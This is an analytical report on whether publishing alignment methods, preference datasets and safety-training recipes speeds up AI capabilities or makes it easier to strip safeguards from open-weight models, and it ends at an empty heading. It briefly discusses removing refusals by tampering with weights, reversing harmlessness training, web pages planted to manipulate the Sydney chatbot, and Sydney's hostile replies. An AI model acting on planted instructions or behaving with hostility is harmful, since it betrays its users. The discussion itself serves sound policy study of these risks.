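# Capability and safeguard-removal risks of openly publishing alignment methods and data

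## What alignment researchers publish, and the two costs attributed to it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. They publish much of their work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This includes new training methods, detailed accounts of how they trained a particular model, code, datasets of human judgements and sometimes the trained models themselves. Here, an *alignment artefact* means anything they publish from this work, from an idea to a trained model.

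Alignment researchers usually publish so that more developers can make safer models. Critics say this has two drawbacks. First, methods that make models better behaved also tend to make them more useful in general, including *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Second, explaining how developers build *safeguards* into a model (features that limit harmful use, such as a trained habit of declining dangerous requests) may help other people remove them. Judging either criticism requires knowing roughly how a language model gets its behaviour.

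### Post-training, in order

A developer first trains a model to predict text, using an enormous amount of it. The result, a base model, knows a lot but follows requests poorly. All later training is called *post-training*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training. Alignment training is also part of post-training, which makes it harder to separate safety work from capability work.

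Developers usually start with instruction tuning, in which they collect prompts with good example answers and train the base model to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose pipeline became the standard one. A team of 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the instruction-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts.

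Writing a good answer is slow, and picking the better of two is often easier. So developers next collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Developers then use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

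Once the developer has a reward model, a person no longer needs to judge every answer. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text like the text it was fitted on. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

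### One preference pair, worked through

The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that one contestant beats the other. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A explains the vinegar method, answer B recommends buying a new kettle, and the labeller prefers A. The reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, that the labeller prefers A. The training loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the label, is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice would be only 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model to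 reduce the average loss over tens of thousands of such pairs. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73.

The calculation is the same if the kettle example is replaced with a maths problem, where A is correct and B is wrong, or a request to help plan a bank robbery, where A declines and B helps. If the labeller prefers A and the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. Helpfulness, correctness and refusal of harm affect the calculation only through the label. Much of the dispute over publication arises because a better method for learning from preferences can therefore be used with any preferences.

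Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can keep the Bradley–Terry formula and drop the separate reward model. They proved that, for RLHF's objective, an answer's score equals a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving that answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so a developer can put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on the pairs. In the kettle example, with β set at 0.5, a gap of 1.0 means training has multiplied the odds of A against B by about 7.4. The probability and the loss are again 0.73 and 0.31. This method, called DPO, needs no reinforcement learning loop.

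*Safety training* is the part of post-training meant to make a model decline harmful requests and behave safely. It mostly uses the methods described above with different pairs of replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic collected these pairs. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the picked reply had to be treated as the worse one when training a harmless assistant. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) fitted mainly to one kind of pair did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery would also be harmful. Models fitted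 to a mixture did well on both kinds.

Safety training can also come separately and late. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers started with assistants trained only to be helpful, then trained them to be harmless as well. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues ran eight stages in sequence, covering instruction tuning, reasoning, coding, several kinds of tool use and, finally, RLHF. None of the first seven stages explicitly evaluates the final answer for harmful content, so a developer who copied the recipe but stopped one stage early would have most of the capability and no stage aimed at harmlessness.

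### What each kind of artefact lets a reader do

DPO is an example of an *idea*. Before it appeared, a developer with preference pairs had to fit a reward model and then run a reinforcement learning procedure that Rafailov and colleagues called complex and often unstable. With DPO, the developer could treat the task as ordinary classification, but still had to find the pairs, a starting model and the computers.

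A written recipe such as Rufus-Air instead saves other teams the effort of finding out which methods work. Chang and colleagues complained that the post-training details a team would need are the ones developers disclose least, and they published theirs, including their failures. For instance, they found that training on one unfiltered public set of prompts damaged the model's coding. Another team can now avoid that mistake, but it would still need the hardware. Instruction tuning alone used 512 specialised chips for about 13 days.

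*Code* gives engineers a version of the described method that they can run. For example, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) released the open-instruct repository alongside its models and datasets. A team that adopts the repository still has to understand the method well enough to adapt it, but doesn't have to build the training software.

Anyone who downloads a public preference dataset can fit a reward model or run DPO without hiring crowdworkers to label comparisons. The best-known example is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public release of its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The core part of the collection held 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harm. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that people would rather reuse public preference data than gather their own. Safety researchers also make datasets for testing models, and these carry a more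 obvious hazard. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that other actors could train their models on datasets meant to test for dangerous capabilities.

Alignment researchers also publish *weights*, the trained parameters of a model, which need not be a chatbot. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, is a reward model that anyone can download and use to score answers without preference labels. Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, ignored the human labels during training and used the Skywork model for every score. One published artefact can therefore replace part of another, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without either.

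Researchers can also publish part of an artefact. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure, which would let developers show the evidence that a method works while withholding prompts, weights or attack details that could add to capability. The analogy is with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and reports of side effects but not the synthesis route.

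### The two claims, stated exactly

People often run the two complaints together, and often leave out the comparison that gives each one its meaning.

The **capability claim** is that publishing an alignment artefact makes open-weight models more capable at a given date than they would have been had the artefact stayed private.

The **safeguard claim** is that removing the safeguards of open-weight models takes less skill, money or time than it would if researchers had not published a given alignment artefact.

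Both are causal claims, and the second half of each sentence is the hard part to establish because it depends on the *counterfactual effect* of publishing. This is the difference between the world with the publication and the world without it, where other people would have kept working and might have found the same thing later.

The capability claim rests on an old idea in the field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) used the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that result from safety work, and listed modelling user preferences as an example. This report calls such gains *capability spillover*. Ample evidence shows that preference training can produce them. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. They also saw scores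 fall on some standard tests, a loss they called an *alignment tax*. Bai and colleagues found a similar loss in small models, but their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests given without worked examples, which means the tax was negative for large models.

But these experiments compare a model that had the training with one that didn't, while the capability claim is about the difference between a world where outsiders could read about the training and one where they couldn't. A method can work very well even if publishing it made little difference. Suppose a lab publishes a dataset in January and open-weight models gain five points on some test. If another group would have released an equally good dataset in September, publication raised scores by five points for eight months and by roughly nothing after that. If developers already had a good substitute in January, publication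 added nothing. The experiments can also understate publication's effect, since an early release may prompt follow-up work that nobody would otherwise have done, and the gap between the two worlds then keeps growing.

The safeguard claim concerns *tampering*, which means changing an open-weight model's parameters or internal workings after release so that its safeguards fail. *Tamper resistance* is how much effort and skill that takes. A model with no safety training has no safeguards to remove. If a developer added refusals only because somebody had published a way to do it, then publication led to the safeguard and may also have made it easier to remove, so the fair baseline is a model that never refused.

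Published alignment methods could plausibly help someone train a harmful model. Bai and colleagues pointed out that someone who can train a model to be harmless can, at the most naive level, "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. They noted that this had already happened by accident in an earlier project, when a bug reversed the reward and produced a model that wrote fluent text with a negative slant. The accident shows that the method works in both directions, but not whether outsiders needed a publication to learn that.

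Either claim could be true without harm following. More capable open-weight models also do more useful work, and removing a safeguard causes harm only if someone then misuses the model and could not have got the same help elsewhere. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) presents a well-known framework for weighing disclosure, but it covers only direct, intentional misuse. It leaves out careless use, wider effects such as military instability, and the non-security benefits of publishing.

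### Publishing a method is not releasing a model

These claims are separate from the better-known argument over whether companies should release model weights at all, though the two are easily confused. Bengio and colleagues warn that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model much more easily than from one that stays on a company's servers, and that the company can't monitor what users do with the model or recall the copies. These risks come from releasing the weights, and would exist even if the company published nothing about its training methods.

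Publishing alignment work and releasing model weights are separate decisions, and developers often do one without the other. Anthropic published HH-RLHF but kept the weights of the assistants it trained on the data. Many developers release weights without the training code or datasets. So a demonstration that someone can remove a downloaded model's refusals is evidence about weight release. It would bear on the safeguard claim only if it showed that something alignment researchers had published let the person do this faster or more cheaply.

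The two debates do share a useful idea. People who assess weight releases often ask about *marginal risk*, meaning how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Assessing published alignment work involves the same kind of counterfactual. Bengio and colleagues caution that even if each release in a series adds an acceptably small risk, the total can be large, and this applies to publications too.

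### The benefits claimed on the other side

The case for publishing rests on *diffusion benefits*, the reduction in risk when more developers and researchers can use and check alignment work. Bai and colleagues argued that safety research needs a community able to test systems and reproduce results, and that this is nearly impossible while each company keeps its knowledge of alignment to itself. They also argued that safety across the industry could suffer if companies guarded alignment as a commercial advantage. They hoped that an independent body might one day build preference datasets with input from a wider public, so that private companies would not be alone in deciding how AI should behave.

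Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) also argued, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that companies that disclose how they used RLHF are easier to audit and hold to account. Bengio and colleagues put more weight on access, arguing that other people can better understand models and adapt them to new uses when developers share data, code, evaluation tools and documentation as well as weights.

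Bai and colleagues went further than most by writing that, although people can use language models for harm, the same argument did not seem to apply to alignment data. A page later they called AI technologies dual-use and worried that people could use preference modelling and RLHF for censorship, fraud and misinformation. Perhaps they saw a difference between a dataset and a technique. But the technique needs a dataset, and publishing labelled pairs saves careless developers as much money on crowdworkers as it saves careful ones.

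## Theoretical arguments about when publishing safety research does harm

If a published dataset saves careful and careless developers the same amount of money, its effect on risk depends on how many of each there are and on what they would have done without it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed a way to analyze such questions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after OpenAI held back the largest versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 out of concern that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor before the public.

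### Who gains from disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers, meaning anyone who would misuse the research, would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. They also ask whether attackers who read the publication have the skill and money to act on it. Publication most helps those who can use a result but couldn't have found it themselves, a range of capability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what is published. A new insight mostly helps experts who nearly had it already. Code mostly helps less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper, and model weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

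The same questions apply to defenders, but defenders also need a remedy. Publication helps them more if many people will look for one, if a good one exists and if it spreads easily. Software flaws largely meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 that anyone with an ordinary key could work out the master key to a building, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand.

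Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which cannot be patched. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

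But fake voices and fake text are quite different from preference data or descriptions of safety training. The factors apply to the latter roughly as follows.

| Factor | Software flaw | Preference dataset | Description of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because new flaws keep turning up | Yes, if they can pay for labels | Partly, by experimenting on downloaded models |
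| What else do they need? | Sometimes only a ready-made program | A starting model, training code and computers | A model to alter and the skill to alter it |
| Does defensive knowledge convert into attack? | Yes | Easily, by swapping the labels | Only tests can tell |
| What do defenders gain? | A patch | Cheaper safety training | Outside checks and a better next model |
| How does the remedy spread? | Automatic updates | Through newly trained models | Through company servers, but not to copies already downloaded |

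The dataset is most useful to people who can run a training job but can't easily pay for tens of thousands of labels, which describes attackers and defenders almost equally well. The framework therefore doesn't strongly favor either publishing or withholding it, and the answer depends on how many of these people mean well.

The risks and benefits of publishing a description of safety training are clearer, and they depend on where the model runs. Auditors gain a lot from such a description because outsiders can rarely learn how a developer trained its model's refusals unless the developer tells them. If auditors find a weakness in a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can fix it for every user at once. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so publishing the description is more likely to help defenders when the model is closed.

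Researchers often excuse a risky publication on the grounds that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude this excuse, which makes publication look worse, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is sensible as a norm, since otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse to publish. But it's a poor way to measure the effect of one publication, because another group may in fact have been about to publish the same thing.

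The framework is about misuse, so it has little bearing on the capability claim, the worry that alignment work speeds up AI development as a whole.

### An exchange rate between safety and capability

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, offered a simple estimate of that cost in 2023. He gave it in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post that argued against advancing AI capability for the sake of alignment. His estimate uses three quantities:

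- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster) as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much those researchers advance capability by accident, relative to how much they would if they worked on it directly.
- C is how bad it is to speed up capability by a month, relative to how good it is to speed up safety research by a month.

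Suppose the whole AI field works for a month. If the safety researchers had worked on capability, they would have contributed A months of capability progress. They worked on safety instead, so they contributed A × B months by accident. Each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, and the researchers produced one month of safety progress. So

cost ÷ benefit = A × B × C

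Christiano guessed that A was 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research, that B was about 10%, and that C was about 10. With these guesses, the harm is 1% of the benefit (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) if A is 1%, and 10% of the benefit if A is 10%. The harm would exceed the benefit only if C were greater than 1 ÷ (A × B), which is 1,000 when A is 1% and 100 when A is 10%.

These thresholds are very high given what C measures. If powerful AI arrives a month early, people lose a month of all useful preparation, including safety research. Christiano's figure of 10 implies that safety research is about a tenth of that preparation, whereas a C of 1,000 would make it a thousandth. He expected C to rise as the wider world began to adapt to AI, so 10 is probably too low by now, but C would have to rise a long way to reach these thresholds.

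He also thought the formula overstated the harm. It assumes that only capability research brings powerful AI closer, but he put that research's share below 30% and attributed the rest to factors such as better hardware and experience with products. His own estimate of the harm was therefore closer to 1%.

The weak point is B. Christiano acknowledged that many people in the safety community would put it nearer 1, and that some would say 10 for the best alignment work. With C at 10, the cost as a share of the benefit becomes:

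| | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

B is also an average over a whole field, and individual projects can differ greatly from it. If 100 safety projects are equally valuable to safety, and 99 have a B of 0.01 while one has a B of 10, the average is about 0.11, very close to Christiano's guess. But with A at 10% and C at 10, the one unusual project does ten times as much harm as good, while each of the others does harm equal to 1% of its benefit. So someone can accept his estimate for the field and still have good reason to worry about a particular dataset or method, especially one that many developers adopt.

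Christiano offered another reason for thinking that faster progress does less harm than it seems to. Progress now tends to slow later progress because it uses up some of the easy gains. For example, if AI were a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner. People would lose a year of preparation at today's stage but gain half a year shortly before powerful AI arrives. If time in that later period is worth twice as much for safety, the loss and gain are equal. As of 2023, he still thought faster progress was probably bad on balance.

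The post argued the opposite, that small early gains compound into large ones. A reply showed that this doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. If capability doubles every year, a sudden 10% gain brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the gain comes now or in five years. The time lost stays at seven weeks even though the gap in capability keeps widening. More time is lost only if the early gain also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investors. The post said that early gains do this too, which is the better version of its argument.

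### Safety work that has to wait its turn

The formula treats all months of safety progress as roughly equivalent. Nate Soares thinks this is a mistake because safety progress has to happen in series, while capability progress can happen in parallel. Christiano disagreed and complained that Soares had given no real evidence.

In the example behind this view, aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work, however many people join in. If powerful AI is 26 years away, any work that brings it two years closer prevents alignment from being finished in time, even if that work completes all 900 parallel person-years, because the slow pieces need 25 years and only 24 would remain.

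In this example, the harm from losing two years depends heavily on when powerful AI would otherwise arrive. The slow pieces would still finish in time if it is 40 years away, and would not have finished anyway if it is 15 years away. The lost years matter only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who gives that window a 5% chance should think the acceleration lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, and that a single dataset that saves the field a week lowers it by far less. This makes the example less frightening than it first looks, though many small accelerations can still add up to two years.

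The evidence that some parts of alignment research must be slow comes from the history of mathematics and physics, where some advances had to wait for a new generation to rebuild the basic concepts. That history is suggestive, but it doesn't show that alignment needs anything similar. If it does, the argument counts more against publishing alignment methods and data than against publishing most other safety research. Many teams can work in parallel on training with human preferences and observing how current models behave, so publishing this work saves the labour that is easiest to buy. But mainstream work of this kind is also what other people are most likely to discover within a few months or years, so publishing it probably loses less time.

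### Publishing almost nothing

Some alignment researchers would keep nearly all ideas about AI within private circles. They point out that capability research has far more people and money than alignment research. They also believe that an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than an unaligned one, and that any alignment design is only a few changes away from a dangerous one. They conclude that publishing a result will mostly speed up capability research. Their most unusual premise is that people who worry about alignment tend to reason better. If so, alignment researchers are more likely to have already worked out what they need, and capability researchers gain more from reading the same paper.

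The obvious reply compares headcounts, but it leaves out how much harm capability progress does relative to the good that safety progress does. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher. If every safety researcher switched to capability, capability would speed up by about 10%. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their speed, safety would lose 50% of its progress. Comparing only those percentages makes secrecy look much worse than publishing. With Christiano's C of 10, however, a 10% gain in capability over a month does as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. Secrecy that prevented all spillover would then be worth the lost half-month if B were above 0.5, but not at his own guess of 0.1.

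The premise about better reasoning may be backwards. Capability researchers can test an idea by training a model and seeing whether it predicts text better. Alignment researchers often have no such test, so they depend more on other people to point out their mistakes.

Critics of secrecy also point out that the field produces far too many ideas for anyone to try, and that researchers ignore most of them until somebody shows that they work. This is a good defence of publishing an essay, but a much weaker one of publishing a dataset or a recipe, which are useful to everyone because they provide the evidence that loose ideas lack. Chang and colleagues, for example, reported which of their post-training choices worked and which failed, and a developer can test a preference dataset simply by training on it.

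### Deciding case by case

A more moderate proposal concerns *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Understanding networks better could help people improve them. A finding might suggest a better design, inspire someone else to find one, or help engineers locate faults faster.

So far there are only a few clear examples of interpretability research contributing to capabilities. Two groups working on capabilities cited Anthropic's research on *induction heads*, the parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, as a core motivation, and they confirmed this when asked. Disagreement about how many examples there are is mostly about what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* uses a broader definition that includes informal study of attention, the mechanism that lets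 a model draw on earlier words, and credits that study with many fundamental improvements.

The proposed rule is to weigh how much each piece of work advances alignment against how much it could help other people advance capabilities. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely and show high-risk work to a few trusted people first. For work in between, they could use a specialist forum, a preprint or a conference, with each option reaching more readers who have no interest in safety than the one before. A basic discovery about how networks learn would need much more thought before publication than another example of a known mechanism. A few findings probably account for most of the effect, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that a more important one will be harmless, and publication can't be undone.

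Advancing alignment more than capability isn't enough to justify publishing a paper. If a month of capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of alignment progress does good, a paper that brings alignment forward by two months and capability by one does five times as much harm as good. Limited circulation also suits some artefacts badly. A few trusted readers can check an interpretability result, but a preference dataset is valuable largely because many developers can train on it.

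Someone also has to weigh the benefits and harms of each publication. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* tried to adapt Christiano's formula to single publications by comparing the researchers who would use a result for alignment with those who would use it for capability. A larger A means more harm in the original formula but favors publishing in the adapted version, so multiplying the three numbers no longer gives a sensible answer. The post's author also admitted that hard numbers were practically impossible to find.

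Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that newcomers already worry far too much about the harm their first papers might do, and that some leave the field out of anxiety. The author later agreed and added a note withdrawing much of the original advice. Nanda's point is persuasive for a student's first project, but it doesn't help a company about to release data from a flagship model, where the stakes are higher and experienced people can judge the risks.

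### When alignment works as intended

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that progress in alignment can also do harm, whereas every argument so far counts it as a benefit. The paper discusses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a future AI that surpasses people in virtually every intellectual task. It argues that a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, but they might want to rule everyone else. Nobody can carry out such a plan with a system they can't control, so successful alignment removes an obstacle to catastrophic misuse.

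They conclude that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. But they see this as a tradeoff that needs evidence, and accept that some approaches could in principle avoid it. They suggest that the same tradeoff may exist for today's systems, though with less at stake.

The argument that publishing alignment research does harm depends on whom a model is aligned with. A malicious user is helped by a model that follows their instructions and hindered by one that refuses some of them. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model leaves a system that follows instructions well, partly because of alignment research.

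It's less clear that secrecy would help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry both about a small group having a monopoly on aligned AGI and about many people having access, since any one of them might try to dominate the rest. Publishing alignment methods makes a monopoly less likely and wide access more likely. Their argument gives no reason to think either danger is larger.

Governments and companies can also misuse alignment methods on existing systems. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally giving censors better tools. A developer can use the same training to make a model refuse questions about bombs or about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, and that about half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist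 Party.

This is good evidence that alignment methods work for censorship, but weak evidence that the censorship depended on their publication. Ball and Hackemann focus on states and large AI developers, which have money and skilled staff and so lie near the top of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone or beyond it. The Chinese authorities also seem not to have relied on open preference data. They blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, in 2023, while the Communist Party's newspaper was building its own training corpus. Published techniques may still have saved Chinese developers some time, but a dataset of American crowdworkers' preferences would do little to help enforce the party line.

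Ball and Hackemann think alignment research is necessary to prevent serious harm, so they don't want it to stop. They would rather see competition between many models, better audits of what developers have trained their models to do, more public education and more thought from researchers about misuse. Competition and audits would be harder if developers kept their alignment methods secret.

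## The dispute over whether publishing RLHF sped up AI

People most often cite RLHF as an example of alignment work speeding up AI. Alignment researchers developed it, OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off a rush of investment. Critics conclude that alignment research accelerated the technology it was meant to make safe. Most of the debate took place in early 2023, in the comments under a post by Christiano, and it resumed in 2026.

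### From a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues published a method for training AI agents on human preferences, having tried it on simple behaviours in toy environments. Geoffrey Irving then started a team at OpenAI that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. This work led in 2022 to InstructGPT, a small model that raters preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

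OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In a study quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The models behind it are long obsolete and are relevant here only as evidence about whether publishing RLHF sped up AI.

### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objection

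Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought RLHF had added little to what AI companies could earn at the time, because supervised imitation, as in instruction tuning, worked nearly as well and companies could fix many obvious problems with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have built it by then anyway.

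In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He didn't think this did much harm, since so few people in 2018 were doing work that an extra week would have helped.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed a bottleneck to commercial use. Earlier chatbots often produced controversial statements, and RLHF gave companies finer control over that. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of its success was due to RLHF.

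Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't make people notice much sooner. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened without the method.

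### Dollars and weeks

At first, Christiano thought the $10 billion estimate was far too high. Many other things had shaped investment in AI, including Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI, and giving each of them this much credit would add up to far more than the total investment. Another commenter explained why that needn't be a mistake. If a company would not have been started without both of its founders, each founder's effect is one whole company, so their effects add up to two companies even though only one exists.

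Much of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting everything spent on AI in 2023, including inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, which he guessed was $200–500 billion. He supposed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that products like ChatGPT accounted for half of that variation. He therefore attributed $50–125 billion to products, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20%. Christiano was willing to accept a rise of 2–5% in such a broad total. Neither had much data, and another commenter thought the big technology companies would spend only about $50 billion combined.

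Christiano preferred to ask how much sooner the investment had arrived. He guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

Habryka estimated the speedup at 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, so it should count three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. This worried him even apart from the speedup, because he expected regulation to be harder with Google and Microsoft both competing.

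These estimates are for ChatGPT, so estimating RLHF's effect means multiplying them by its share of ChatGPT's success. Habryka put that share at half or more, which gives at least 4–8 weeks on his numbers. Christiano expected a ChatGPT trained on good example dialogues to have had a very similar effect, so on his view the share is close to zero. They therefore disagreed much more about the effect of RLHF than about the effect of ChatGPT.

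### How much RLHF added to imitation

Comparing two OpenAI models looked like a natural test of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that 003 was a real but modest improvement. A developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, and said the big jump had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. Someone else had found 002 unimpressive at conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

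This test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of human feedback. According to one commenter's reading of OpenAI's documentation, 002 learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. If so, it also learned from human feedback, and the comparison only shows what a particular reinforcement learning algorithm added, not how good chatbots would have been if nobody had thought of training them on human ratings. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, so even the modest improvement may not all be due to RLHF.

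*What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, sides with Habryka and cites InstructGPT against Christiano. OpenAI's headline comparison was between InstructGPT, which had both supervised training and RLHF, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had neither, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. The essay says in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter model had already had supervised training. If that were right, RLHF would have beaten imitation with a model a hundredth of the size. The essay also concedes that InstructGPT may have been fitted too closely to its labellers' tastes.

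Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, offers stronger support for Habryka's view because he had expected RLHF to fail. After Irving's team used it to build a chatbot called Sparrow, Hassabis said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But his comparison, too, was with raw models, which he had found dull to talk to.

Average quality may be the wrong measure. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which worry companies a lot when they decide whether to release a chatbot. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to be an example. In February 2023, its replies were so erratic and hostile that a commenter called it "economically unviable", and the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

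Even if Gwern was right, Sydney is weak evidence, because it shows only that a bad chatbot could be built without RLHF, which nobody had denied. Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, a weakness ChatGPT did not have at the time.

### Whether anyone else would have built it

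Habryka also doubted that others were about to build RLHF. He noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have done so, and he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearer two and a half years, which helps his case.

Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano therefore expected that he would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the project if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI.

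The history recounted in the essay supports Habryka on this point. Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety, and he presented WebGPT, the web-browsing model that led directly to ChatGPT, partly as an alignment project. DeepMind isn't an independent case either, since Irving had brought his experience there from OpenAI.

But Christiano's account also predicts that nobody else would have built RLHF by 2022. He thought companies would build it once it was worth a lot of money, and OpenAI had started long before then. Anyone who read about the method in 2017 could also no longer invent it independently. A lab that adopted it in 2021 would look like a follower even if it would otherwise have invented it a year later.

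*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI company Conjecture, gives a reason to expect a longer wait before a useful idea was put to use. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and the market put little pressure on them before ChatGPT. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Conjecture rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same work, because the accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher used it.

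### If the work was replaceable

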